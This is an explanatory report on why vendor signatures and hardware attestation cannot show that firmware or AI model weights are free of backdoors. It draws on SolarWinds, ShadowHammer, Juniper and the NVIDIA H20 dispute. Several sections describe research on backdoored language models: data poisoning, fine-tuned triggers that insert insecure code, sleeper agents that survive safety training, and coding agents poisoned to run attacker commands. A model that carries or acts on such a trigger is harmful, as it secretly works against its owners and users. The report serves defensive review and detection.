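# Detecting backdoors in vendor-signed model weights and firmware updates

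## What does a hardware root of trust check, and what does it leave unchecked?

Organisations that run AI systems regularly install firmware and model weights made by other companies. Firmware is the software stored on a device that runs its processors and controllers beneath the operating system. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model turns inputs into outputs. Vendors release new versions of both, and many digitally sign each one. The customer, meaning the organisation deciding whether to install a signed update, can use the signature to confirm that the file came from the vendor.

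The signature does not show whether the file contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately added and that serves someone other than the owner of the device or model. The trigger is the input or condition that activates the backdoor, and the payload is what the backdoor then does. In the firmware of an accelerator (a chip, such as a GPU, used to run AI models), the trigger might be a certain string of bytes, and the payload might be copying the chip's memory to an outsider. In a model, the trigger might be a phrase in the prompt, and the payload might be a security flaw in the code that the model writes. Until the trigger occurs, the device or model works as its owner expects.

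Malicious files can carry genuine signatures. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders put their code into a vendor's product before the vendor signed it. The checks devices run on signed updates are still worth having because they stop several real attacks, but they can only catch violations of the specific conditions they test.

### How a device checks an update

A hardware root of trust is the fixed circuitry, code and keys on which all of a device's later identity and integrity checks depend. *Roots of Trust are difficult*, by the security developer Matthew Garrett (writing as mjg59, 2023), explains why these checks need hardware. Firmware can verify an operating system's signature before starting it, but an attacker who replaces the firmware can make it accept any operating system and report a false state. Something else therefore has to verify the firmware first, and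 the chain of checks has to start with a part that the attacker cannot rewrite.

Caliptra is an open design for a hardware root of trust. According to the slide presentation *Caliptra* (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), chip makers build it into data-centre processors as a small block of circuitry with its own code, and its founding companies are AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware organisation that hosts the project, publishes the full specification, also titled *Caliptra*, so anyone can read which conditions an update has to meet. Commercial accelerators have comparable features. NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs offer attestation, a signed report of what a device is running, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. AMD's MI455X has a silicon root of trust, according to Jon Peddie Research.

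To sign an update file U, the vendor first computes its hash, H(U), a short number (384 bits in Caliptra) that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The vendor then uses a secret private key to compute a signature s from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact hash.

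The device also needs to know which public key to accept. With Caliptra, the manufacturer burns a hash of the vendor's public keys into fuses, which are bits on the chip that nobody can change back once they are set. When new firmware arrives for Caliptra itself, code in the chip's read-only memory (ROM) goes through twelve steps:

- Four steps concern keys. The ROM compares the vendor's list of keys with the hash in the fuses, and the active keys with the list. It compares the device owner's keys with a separate fuse value, if the owner has set one. It also confirms that the vendor key in use is not on the revoked list.
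- Four steps concern signatures. The ROM computes one digest for the vendor and one for the owner, and verifies a signature on each.
- Three steps compare hashes. The signatures cover the hash of a table of contents, and the table holds the hashes of the two firmware images, so the ROM checks the table and then each image.
- One step compares a version number with a counter in the fuses.

In the fuller of Caliptra's two operating modes, this firmware then authenticates a manifest and uses it to authorise the rest of the chip's firmware.

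The version counter is meant to stop an attacker from reinstalling an older, genuine release that has a known vulnerability but still has a valid signature. Each Caliptra image carries a security version number, and CHIPS Alliance specifies that the ROM must not start an image whose number is lower than the counter, even if its signature is valid. This number is separate from the ordinary release number, and the designers expect vendors to raise it sparingly. NVIDIA's Hopper systems have a similar limit. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a system with HGX firmware 1.8.0 or later has no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

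A counter of this kind can also prevent a customer from going back to a clean release. If a malicious update has a higher security version number, and the counter in the fuses goes up after installation, the ROM will reject the release the customer was running before. The customer then has to wait for the vendor to produce a newer clean one. This is one reason to examine an update before installing it and not only afterwards.

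Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. Caliptra's ROM verifies the firmware at every cold start, and again when an operator replaces the firmware on a running machine. If someone alters the stored copy of U between checks, the device will not run it. An unaltered copy passes each check for the same reasons it passed the first.

### What attestation adds

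A customer that has thousands of accelerators, or rents them from a cloud company, also wants to check them remotely. With attestation, each device provides a signed report stating its identity and the hashes of the software it has loaded. Garrett's argument also applies to this report, which has to cover whether signature checking was on and which keys the device accepted. Otherwise, a chip that checks signatures against an attacker's key would look the same as a sound one. Caliptra's measurements include the key hashes and the state of the debugging and anti-rollback settings.

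According to NVIDIA, a Blackwell GPU's signing key has been in the silicon since manufacture, and neither software nor firmware can read it. Part of the GPU's firmware, the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory on the board, and the driver on the host computer loads the rest. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure*, the GPU signs measurements of both parts and of its fuses, but NVIDIA's attestation does not check the host's driver directly.

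A list of hashes is useful only if a verifier can compare it with reference values, and for NVIDIA's GPUs those values come from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Reference Integrity Manifest service, the company generates the values as part of its driver and VBIOS builds, signs them, and keeps them in an online repository that verifiers consult. The sample file in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, for the GB100 Blackwell chip, contains a driver version, a list of SHA-384 hashes, the name of NVIDIA Corporation as creator of both the software and the manifest, and a signature.

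This arrangement makes sense for catching outsiders, since NVIDIA knows better than anyone what its firmware should hash to. It also means that the build which produces a malicious file produces the matching reference value at the same moment. The verifier's results have the same character. Among the fields in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* are whether the verifier could fetch the VBIOS manifest, whether the versions match and whether secure boot is on. (A dishonest vendor could even publish an extra reference value for a file that only one customer receives, a trick that transparency logs, which are public append-only records of released files, are meant to expose.)

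In these conditions, K is the public key, s is the signature, v(U) is the security version number of the update U, c is the counter in the fuses, and r is the vendor's published reference value.

| Check | Condition | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Key | H(K) equals the value in the fuses | A signature made with the attacker's own key |
| Signature | Verify(K, H(U), s) is true | Any change to U after signing |
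| Version counter | v(U) ≥ c | Reinstalling an old release with known holes |
| Secure boot | The conditions above hold again at start-up | A change to the stored copy |
| Attestation | H(loaded file) = r | Other software running without the verifier's knowledge |

These conditions depend only on the hash, signature and version number of the file U. Suppose the vendor, knowingly or not, puts U′, the same update with a backdoor added, through its ordinary release process. The process produces the hash H(U′), a valid signature on that hash, a version number at or above the counter, and a new reference value r′ = H(U′). U′ therefore meets every condition in the table, as U did. A longer key or a stronger hash function would make no difference, because none of the conditions tests what the file does when it runs.

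In their slides for the 2023 Hot Chips conference, a yearly meeting of chip designers, Caliptra's designers compared it to a door that records who enters a room, and wrote that they "don't care about décor, just security at entry and exit."

### What remains true when the firmware is malicious

Some protections still work even if the vendor signs U′. For the most valuable secrets, the Caliptra specification assumes an attacker who controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own, so the hardware keeps the device's root secret where no software can read it. An attacker with a backdoor in the firmware could not copy that secret and use it to set up a counterfeit device elsewhere.

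Malicious firmware also cannot easily hide which file it is. Caliptra's ROM hashes the first stage of firmware before running it and signs a certificate containing the hash. The first stage then does the same for the second. A malicious second stage cannot change the certificate containing its hash. A malicious first stage is worse, because it holds the key that certifies the second stage and could certify a false hash. The specification therefore has the verifier reject the device unless the first stage's hash conforms to "a known-good value". If the vendor signed the malicious first stage and published its hash, the hash will match and the verifier will trust whatever that stage certifies.

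Checking firmware against known-good hashes depends on someone having correctly judged which versions are good. CHIPS Alliance gives an example with three firmware versions, where A and C are presumed good and B is known to be bad. A device keeps a cumulative record of the firmware it has run since its last cold start, and B cannot erase its own entry, so a verifier can show that a device now running C ran B an hour earlier. This helps with cleaning up after an attack, because the operator can find every machine that ran B and has not had a cold start since. But someone has to discover by other means that B is bad, and until then its hash is as acceptable as the other two.

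All of this also depends on the root of trust working correctly. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to assess Caliptra in August and September 2023 (NCC Group, 2023). Such an audit can make a customer more confident that an outsider cannot bypass the twelve steps, but it does not cover the updates that later pass through the root of trust.

### Unsigned firmware on Mali GPUs

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, show what can happen without these checks. Each contains a small microcontroller that schedules work and can access protected areas of the GPU's memory. On ordinary systems, the driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from a folder on the main computer, and nothing verifies a signature. Lu, Deng and colleagues published an attack on this gap, called MOLE, in 2025. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can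 replace Arm's firmware with their own. The replacement can read protected memory at more than 40 megabytes per second. It can also change an AI model's output, for example by flipping a classification, while the device appears to work normally.

Hasan proposed a defence that moves firmware loading out of the operating system. The driver passes the firmware package to the secure monitor, the most privileged layer of software on an Arm chip, which an attacker in the kernel does not control. The monitor computes the firmware's SHA-256 hash and verifies the vendor's signature over the hash and a short manifest. It checks that the version number in the manifest is higher than the last one accepted, writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory, and locks that memory so that an attacker cannot swap the firmware after the check.

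In Hasan's tests, all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 attempts to load an old version succeeded without the defence, and none succeeded with it. Verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average over 100 runs and locking took another 0.22, for a total of 1.56.

These figures come from an emulation in Google Colab, an online programming service, with ordinary files standing in for the secure counter. They show that the logic works as intended and that the cryptography takes little computation. They are a poor guide to how long the procedure would take on a phone's chip, and Hasan acknowledges that tests on real hardware are still to come. The monitor's version check would probably also need to change, because it rejects a version equal to the last accepted one. Taken literally, that rule would prevent the current firmware from reloading at the next start. Caliptra avoids this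 by rejecting only lower version numbers.

These doubts don't affect the main result that a signature check blocks the MOLE attack as long as the attacker has no valid signature. Hasan assumes the attacker can't get one, because the vendor's private keys are kept in offline hardware out of the attacker's reach. In Hasan's comparison of scenarios, firmware with a valid signature is "Allowed & locked". The comparison of attacks also lists run-time tampering as blocked because the firmware is verified, but that follows only if the vendor's firmware does no tampering of its own. If Arm had signed the MOLE firmware, the monitor would have approved it in the same millisecond and a half, and the lock would then have protected the malicious copy from being overwritten.

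### Signatures on model weights

Firmware checks do not cover the models that run on an accelerator. According to NVIDIA, its GPU attestation measures hardware configuration, firmware, initialisation and runtime states, driver microcode and signed proprietary data. The list does not include model weights. A customer who wants to know where a model came from needs a separate signature on the model.

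The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has standardised a format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). A released model is usually a bundle of files: the weights, configuration files, the tokenizer that cuts text into units the model can process, and sometimes datasets. The signing program hashes every file, writes the hashes into a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature sits in its own file, so the vendor does not have to repackage the model. Verification succeeds if the signature is valid and every file still matches its hash in the manifest. Covering the whole bundle is sensible because an attacker could change the model's behaviour by replacing only the tokenizer.

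The format doesn't specify who signs or what kind of key they use. A company can sign with a certificate from its own internal authority, a certificate it issued to itself, or a bare key with no certificate. It can also use Sigstore, an open-source service that ties a signature to an online identity, so the signer has no long-lived key to protect. To verify a Sigstore signature, the customer enters the expected identity and the provider that vouches for it in the verification command, so they must already know which identity belongs to the vendor. Anyone can sign a model with a self-issued certificate, so a successful verification against one is only as trustworthy as the way the customer obtained the certificate.

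According to Maruseac and colleagues, verification establishes that the expected source published the model and that nobody has tampered with it since. They mention both tampered models and poisoned datasets as risks to the AI supply chain, but the signature exposes only tampering that happens after signing. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the backdoor is already in the weights when the vendor hashes them, so the vendor's signature covers it too.

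If the manifest included the dataset, the customer would learn which dataset file the vendor signed and could examine it, but the hashes would not show that the vendor trained these weights on that file. The OpenSSF group plans to add more information to the format, such as the sources of training data and the hardware used. These entries would make it easier to hold a vendor to its account of how it made the model, but they would still be the vendor's own claims.

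### Authenticity, integrity and harmlessness

An update is authentic if it comes from the vendor it appears to come from. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since the vendor signed it. Both are facts about the file's history, and a device can check them in milliseconds by comparing a few fixed numbers. An update is harmless if it does nothing against the owner's interests, whatever input the device or model receives. This is a claim about behaviour, and a device can't check it the same way because there is no published number to compare against and there are far too many possible inputs to try one by one.

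Being authentic and intact is neither necessary nor sufficient for firmware to be harmless. Secure boot will reject a hobbyist's unsigned firmware even if it is harmless, and it will run U′, which is harmful, because U′ is authentic and intact.

Vendors' descriptions sometimes blur the difference between what attestation checks and what it leaves unchecked. NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Matching hashes are good evidence that a device is authentic and unmodified. They show that it is operating as intended only in the sense that it is running the build NVIDIA released. They don't show whether that build does what NVIDIA's managers, let alone its customers, intended. mjg59 is more careful, and writes that once the checks have run, "we're in the hands of the verified code actually being trustworthy". He adds that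 the code probably has bugs anyway.

After verifying an update's signature, the customer still needs a content check, an examination of what the update does, to learn anything about whether it is harmless. A customer who has examined one copy of a file can use hashes to confirm that every device is running the same file, without repeating the examination on each machine. With Caliptra, the customer can also keep new Caliptra firmware from starting until the content checks are finished. If the customer has set an owner key in the fuses, the ROM will not start that firmware without the customer's signature as well as the vendor's, and the customer can withhold its signature until then.

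## How does malicious content come to carry a vendor's genuine signature?

A vendor signs a release only after finishing it, so malicious content added at any earlier step is signed along with the rest. For firmware, developers write source code, a build system compiles it into a binary, and a signing service signs the result. For a model, engineers gather training data, often start from a base model that someone else released, train the model, and package the weights.

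Attackers have four main ways to get a vendor's genuine signature on malicious content. They can compromise the build system, steal the signing key (or gain use of the signing service), act from inside the vendor or force it to act for them, or poison the training data or base model. The customer sees a valid signature in each case, but the attacks leave different traces elsewhere, and those traces determine which content checks could find the backdoor.

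### SolarWinds and the build system

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Orion is ordinary server software, but SolarWinds built, signed and distributed it much as hardware vendors release firmware.

According to the timeline SolarWinds published in January 2021, the intruders were in its network by 4 September 2019. From 12 September to 4 November they put code into Orion builds, apparently as a test. They deployed the backdoor, which investigators later called SUNBURST, on 20 February 2020, and customers could download the first release containing it from 26 March. In June the intruders removed their tool from the build machines.

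According to the security company CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, the tool ran on the build machine and watched for the compiler to start building Orion. It then swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. Before the swap, it checked the original's hash so that an unexpected version of the file would not break the build and alert the developers. SolarWinds then signed the compiled library like any other. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 14 December 2020, SolarWinds reported that the backdoor came from the build system and was absent from its source code repository.

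In the same filing, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 of the about 33,000 customers it was notifying had installed an affected version. The intruders followed up on far fewer; in February 2021 the White House put the count at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That April, the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the backdoor while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools in late 2020, not while examining an update before installing it. Its analysts traced the intrusion to the company's Orion server and then took the software apart. SolarWinds learned of the backdoor on 12 December, more than eight months after the first infected release, and the next day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down affected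 copies. FireEye also found that SUNBURST waited up to two weeks after installation before contacting its operators, so a customer who tested the update in a laboratory for a few days could have seen nothing unusual.

An attack of this kind adds malicious code to the binary but not to the source repository, so reviewing SolarWinds's source would not have found it. Compiling the same source on a separate, uncompromised machine and comparing the two binaries would have revealed the mismatch, but that comparison requires a reproducible build, which produces an identical binary each time from the same source and tools.

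Attackers could also alter a finished model before its vendor signs it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft's researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a model, without retraining it, so that an agent running on the model would execute an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique, which it calls Lazarus.

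Lazarus makes large changes to a small number of weight vectors, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. Finding these large changes reliably requires comparing the weights with the originals. A vendor that keeps its training checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could do this easily, but a customer would need an earlier or base version of the model that it trusts.

### Stolen keys and hijacked signing services

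An attacker who has the vendor's private key can sign malicious content without touching the build system. In 2023 a ransomware group broke into Micro-Star International (MSI), a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, and leaked source code and private keys. In the leak, the firmware-security company Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a processor runs, using a key hash stored in fuses, as Caliptra does.

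A leak like this is hard to repair. Many PCs use firmware based on the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) standard, which includes the DBX, a revocation list of files and certificates that a machine must refuse. Sarvepalli (2023) explains in *Securing UEFI* that adding a stolen certificate to the list could make computers unusable if they contain legitimate components from the same supplier. The list also shares limited flash storage with the firmware, and customers have to install each update to the list. Meanwhile, any machine with a component from that supplier is at risk, because the UEFI components on a device all have the same high privileges and are not isolated from one another.

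When an attacker signs a file with a stolen key, the vendor has no record of building that file. A customer can therefore detect it without analysing it, by comparing its hash with a list of the vendor's releases. This works only if the attacker can't change the list.

In the ShadowHammer attack, customers received malicious copies of ASUS Live Update from ASUS's own servers, with valid ASUS signatures. The program delivers firmware and driver updates to ASUS computers. Kaspersky, the security company that disclosed the attack in March 2019, found that the attackers had distributed the copies between June and November 2018. More than 57,000 Kaspersky users installed one, and Kaspersky estimated that over a million people did in total. The attackers had modified an ASUS file from 2015, which suggested that they could reach the signing service but not the build system.

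ShadowHammer's backdoor compared the computer's MAC addresses with a built-in list of about 600 and downloaded its second stage only if it found a match. A customer who tested the update on any other computer would have seen normal behaviour. But the binary had to contain the list to make the comparison, and Kaspersky's analysts extracted the list from the samples they collected.

A vendor that signs through Sigstore has no long-lived key to leak, but an attacker can still take over an account or pipeline that has permission to sign. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an example from 1 June 2026, when the operators of a worm called Miasma hijacked publishing credentials and released 32 malicious packages, in more than 90 versions, under a Red Hat name on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The packages had signatures under SLSA, an industry framework for recording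 how software was built. Such a signed record can correctly identify the pipeline that published a package without showing who controlled the pipeline.

### Insiders and compelled vendors

An employee with permission to change the source code can add a backdoor and let the ordinary process build and sign it. A trusted volunteer can do the same, as a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems, did in 2024. If the change is in the source repository, the evidence is the change itself and the record of which account made it. Source reviewers may find the change, though the insider can disguise it as a bug. A reproducible build doesn't help, because compiling the malicious source without tampering produces exactly the binary that the vendor signed.

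A government could also order a vendor to sign something. In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting had used for work. His employer owned the phone and had agreed to the search. The order described a signed software file that would remove the phone's limits on passcode guesses and run only on that phone. Apple challenged the order, arguing that it amounted to building a backdoor, while the government said it was asking for help with a single device. The Justice Department withdrew the case in March after someone outside Apple found another way into the phone, and Apple never produced the file.

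The order to Apple was public, and a company of its size could afford to fight it. A smaller vendor under a secret order might comply, and its customers would then have little evidence of tampering, because the vendor's staff would build the file on the vendor's machines and sign it with the vendor's key. If only one customer received the file, examining everyone else's copy would reveal nothing. A transparency log could expose the extra release if devices refused any file missing from the log. The targeted customer could still examine the binary, but the vendor could make this difficult by withholding the source.

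### Framework's signed UEFI shells

Some signed files are dangerous even though nobody planted anything in them. The computer maker Framework distributed signed UEFI shells so that Linux users could update their firmware. A UEFI shell is a command-line program that runs before the operating system starts. Eclypsium's *BombShell* reports that Framework's shells included a command that can read and change any part of the computer's memory. An attacker who runs the shell can use this command to turn off signature checking for everything that loads afterwards, while the computer still reports that Secure Boot is on. The problem affected roughly 200,000 Framework machines.

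Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, calls the shells "signed backdoors" but also explains that they are legitimate diagnostic tools. They have no hidden purpose, so they are not backdoors in the sense used here. The command is a normal feature of many UEFI shells, and its help text is in the file. Framework's mistake was to sign a powerful tool in a way that let anyone use it.

This difference affects how easily a check can find the problem. Eclypsium's researchers wrote a script that searched each shell for text belonging to the memory command, then ran the shells in an emulator to confirm that it worked. The search succeeded because the programmers had no reason to hide the command. Someone planting a backdoor would avoid such obvious text, or might leave a flaw that looks like carelessness. Finding a dangerous function in a binary therefore doesn't reliably show whether anyone intended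 harm. The customer may not need to know the intent before deciding, since an attacker can exploit an accidental hole just as well.

To fix the problem, Framework had to release shells without the command and then add the old shells to the DBX. The old shells' signatures were still valid, so an attacker could supply a copy. When Eclypsium published its figures, Framework had fixed the shell on seven of its eight affected product lines, one of them in a beta release, but had blocked the old shells on only four.

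### Poisoned data and base models

An AI vendor can sign a backdoored model even if no one has compromised its build machines, keys or staff. If the vendor adopts a poisoned dataset or base model, the backdoor enters through its normal training. Dave Banerjee, who writes about AI security, notes that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the finished model.

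Anthropic researchers tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They added documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual learned numbers) to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They then tested each model on 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the phrase. For a given number of poisoned documents, such as 250 or 500, the attack worked almost equally well at every model size. A vendor therefore can't rely on the volume of clean data in a large training run to dilute the effect of poisoned documents. However, producing gibberish is a crude behavior, and a subtler one might need more poisoned documents.

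Fine-tuning, in which a vendor trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can be even cheaper to poison. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated this in 2026 on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Digital Trends, she first trained a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when she told it not to. She then needed ten poisoned examples to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a user's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

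Larger models were easier to compromise in Paxton-Fear's tests, while Anthropic found that size made almost no difference. Both results could be right, since Anthropic poisoned a model's original training data and Paxton-Fear fine-tuned models that were already trained. Digital Trends gives no success rate, so the demonstration is better evidence of the attack's low cost than of how often it works. Paxton-Fear also controlled the training herself, whereas an outsider would have to get the poisoned examples, or the resulting model, into a vendor's process.

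*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a similar experiment on five open-weight models of different designs. A researcher at the company fine-tuned a backdoor into each with a small set of added weights. Whenever he asked the models to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, they put the payload into the code. They behaved normally on every other task he tried, so a customer who tested such a model on general programming questions would have no reason to suspect it.

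The payload can do more damage in a coding agent, which runs commands as well as writing code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026), a study for Microsoft, examines attacks on such agents through post-training, the stage that adapts an already trained model to particular tasks. An attacker can poison either a dataset used at this stage or the checkpoint from which it starts. Both can lead the agent to run the attacker's code on the machine where it works.

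These two entry points leave different evidence. A vendor that keeps a poisoned dataset can search it later, or remove the suspect examples and retrain. With a poisoned checkpoint, the examples that created the backdoor may exist only on the attacker's computer, leaving the vendor only the weights to examine. Further training by the vendor may not remove the backdoor. Safety training failed to do so in Anthropic's "sleeper agent" experiments, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

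A poisoned checkpoint also makes comparison with a reference model less reliable. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the base model its developer says it came from, which is a good way to find a later edit such as Lazarus. But if the base model already contains the backdoor, the weights responsible could be nearly the same in both, and the comparison might show only harmless fine-tuning.

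### Has a major AI vendor signed a backdoor?

As of November 2026, there is no public evidence of a deliberate backdoor in model weights or accelerator firmware signed by a major AI vendor. Researchers carried out the demonstrations above. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because few outsiders have the access or methods to find a backdoor, and thousands of organisations ran SUNBURST for months without noticing it.

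Attackers have put malicious code into an AI vendor's official software. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November someone published two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents that stole cloud credentials. The toolkit, which had about 190,000 downloads a month, kept working as usual. The attacker uploaded the second release even after the Python Package Index, the public library that hosts the toolkit, had quarantined the first. The attacker clearly had access to publish under the official name, but the attack targeted a software package and involved no model weights.

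A superficially similar case from the previous month is weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered version of Anthropic's coding extension on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor add-ons. It was available to users of the Cursor editor for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them. Cursor reported that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version and said it had no evidence of tampering with the official distribution. Verifying Anthropic's signature, where one is available, is the right defence against such an impostor.

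Particular words can also trigger harmful behaviour in a vendor's model without anyone having planned it. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. From the outside this looks like a backdoor's trigger and payload. CrowdStrike suggested that it could be a side effect of training the model to follow official political positions, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted it.

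### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

The H20 is a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after NVIDIA said it expected to resume sales there, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

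NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, said the chips have no kill switches or spyware either. He argued that such features would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit, and distinguished them from optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone-finding feature. Five days later, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster claimed that the H20 chip could be shut down remotely, and NVIDIA again denied it.

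The regulator published no firmware sample, test result or description of a trigger with its summons. It argued from what US politicians wanted and what engineers could build, which is a reason to examine the chip but does not show what is in it. The proposed US tracking law partly undercuts the accusation, because lawmakers would have less need to require tracking if NVIDIA's chips already had it.

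NVIDIA's denial that its chips contain backdoors doesn't settle whether they do. The company had a strong commercial reason to keep backdoors out, because it could have lost the Chinese market if one were discovered, but it would have had the same reason to deny one that existed. Attestation can't settle the question either, because NVIDIA supplies the reference values.

In August 2025, according to press reports, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and NVIDIA told some suppliers to pause work on it. In December, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. These were trade decisions, and neither government issued a technical finding on the H20 with them. Also in December, NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software that could show customers where their GPUs were running. It repeated that the chips contained no tracking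 hardware or kill switch, and said it planned to publish the source code of the part that customers install.

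## Can reviewing source code expose a backdoor in accelerator firmware?

Source reviewers read the code that a vendor's programmers wrote, which a compiler turns into the binary that a device runs. Source code is the easiest form of firmware to understand because it keeps the names, comments and structure that compilation removes. Reading it can expose a backdoor that an insider put in the source, but not one added during the build, as happened at SolarWinds.

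Most accelerator firmware is proprietary, so the vendor has to agree to the review. The reviewer usually works for an outside security company that has promised to keep the code secret, and the customer sees a summary at most.

### What a reviewer looks for

An accelerator takes commands from the host computer, and its firmware contains a routine for each one. A reviewer can list these routines and compare the list with the documentation. Any command that is undocumented or works without authentication needs an explanation. Reviewers also look for passwords and keys in the code, routines that read memory they don't need, and network traffic that no feature needs.

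The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, tells reviewers in its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) to look for hard-coded credentials, debugging functions left in production builds, unauthenticated interfaces and mishandled cryptographic keys. It also has them describe every function for remote updates, diagnostics and remote control, including legitimate ones, so that customers can decide how far to isolate the device.

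In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the firmware of its NetScreen firewalls. The code created two backdoors. One accepted a fixed password for remote administration. The password looked like a line of debugging text, so a programmer skimming the code could easily miss it. The other weakened the encryption of private connections. ScreenOS generated random numbers with an algorithm called Dual EC, and anyone who chooses one of its constants in a certain way can predict its output. The intruder had replaced Juniper's constant with a new one, which had been in releases since 2012.

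That attack worked only because of another flaw. Juniper had meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the predictable numbers. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) showed that an error in how the code handled a loop counter kept this step from ever running. The error looks like an ordinary slip, but it would also have been a good way to weaken the product on purpose, and the code doesn't show whether it was deliberate.

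Anyone planting a backdoor has good reason to make it look like an ordinary mistake. For example, a command might copy n bytes to the caller, starting at position p in a buffer of L bytes. The code should check that p + n ≤ L. If it checks only that p ≤ L and n ≤ L, a caller who sets both to L receives the L bytes after the buffer, which may belong to another customer's job. Programmers often make this kind of mistake. *Firmly Rooted in Hardware* (d'Antoine, 2020) warned that an attacker could hide behind a subtle logic bug that is triggered only when several conditions hold at once, and that such bugs are very hard to find, especially in poorly written code.

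### How a S.A.F.E. review works

According to Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits*, large cloud companies used to commission their own audits of the same devices, and only some customers saw the results. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, in which a vendor hires an approved company to review its firmware once for everyone. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes how NCC Group, one of the approved companies, conducts these reviews.

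The review starts with a threat model, a document that sets out what the device has to protect, who might attack it and how. The vendor supplies internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. If the vendor already has a threat model, the reviewers check it for gaps. Otherwise, they write one. The threat model helps determine which of three scopes the review will have. Each scope includes the ones before it.

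| Scope | What reviewers examine | Example from NCC Group's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source code of the ROM and firmware, especially whatever an outsider can reach | Obscure bugs in how firmware combines cryptographic functions |
| 2 | Boundaries between the parts of a device | An unclear boundary between a main system and a new protected area, which let one attack the other |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attack | Electrical or other interference with a main chip, which the testers showed was a plausible way past secure boot |

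A vendor can use different scopes for different parts of a chip, for instance Scope 3 for the root of trust and Scope 2 for the main processor cores.

The reviewers then give the vendor a detailed, confidential report. The vendor chooses which vulnerabilities to fix, and the reviewers test the fixes. If the vendor asks, the reviewers also write and sign a short-form, machine-readable report for publication. It identifies the firmware by its hash and gives a severity score and brief summary for each remaining vulnerability.

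The hash in the short-form report is useful for attestation because a customer can compare it with a device's signed measurements to learn whether the device is running the version that an outside company reviewed. A vendor's own reference values cannot show this. Intel planned to demonstrate attestation combined with such reports in October 2023, according to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on a Microsoft blog.

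For the next release, the vendor sends the reviewers the changes, and they concentrate on those and any side effects. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a page advertising the company's reviews, predicts 75 to 90 per cent less code-reading than the first time. This reduction matters because the Open Compute Project expects a review of every production version. IOActive also reports that AI-assisted review will become mandatory in the programme on 1 January 2027. However, concentrating on changes could help an insider who spreads a backdoor over several releases so that each change looks harmless by itself.

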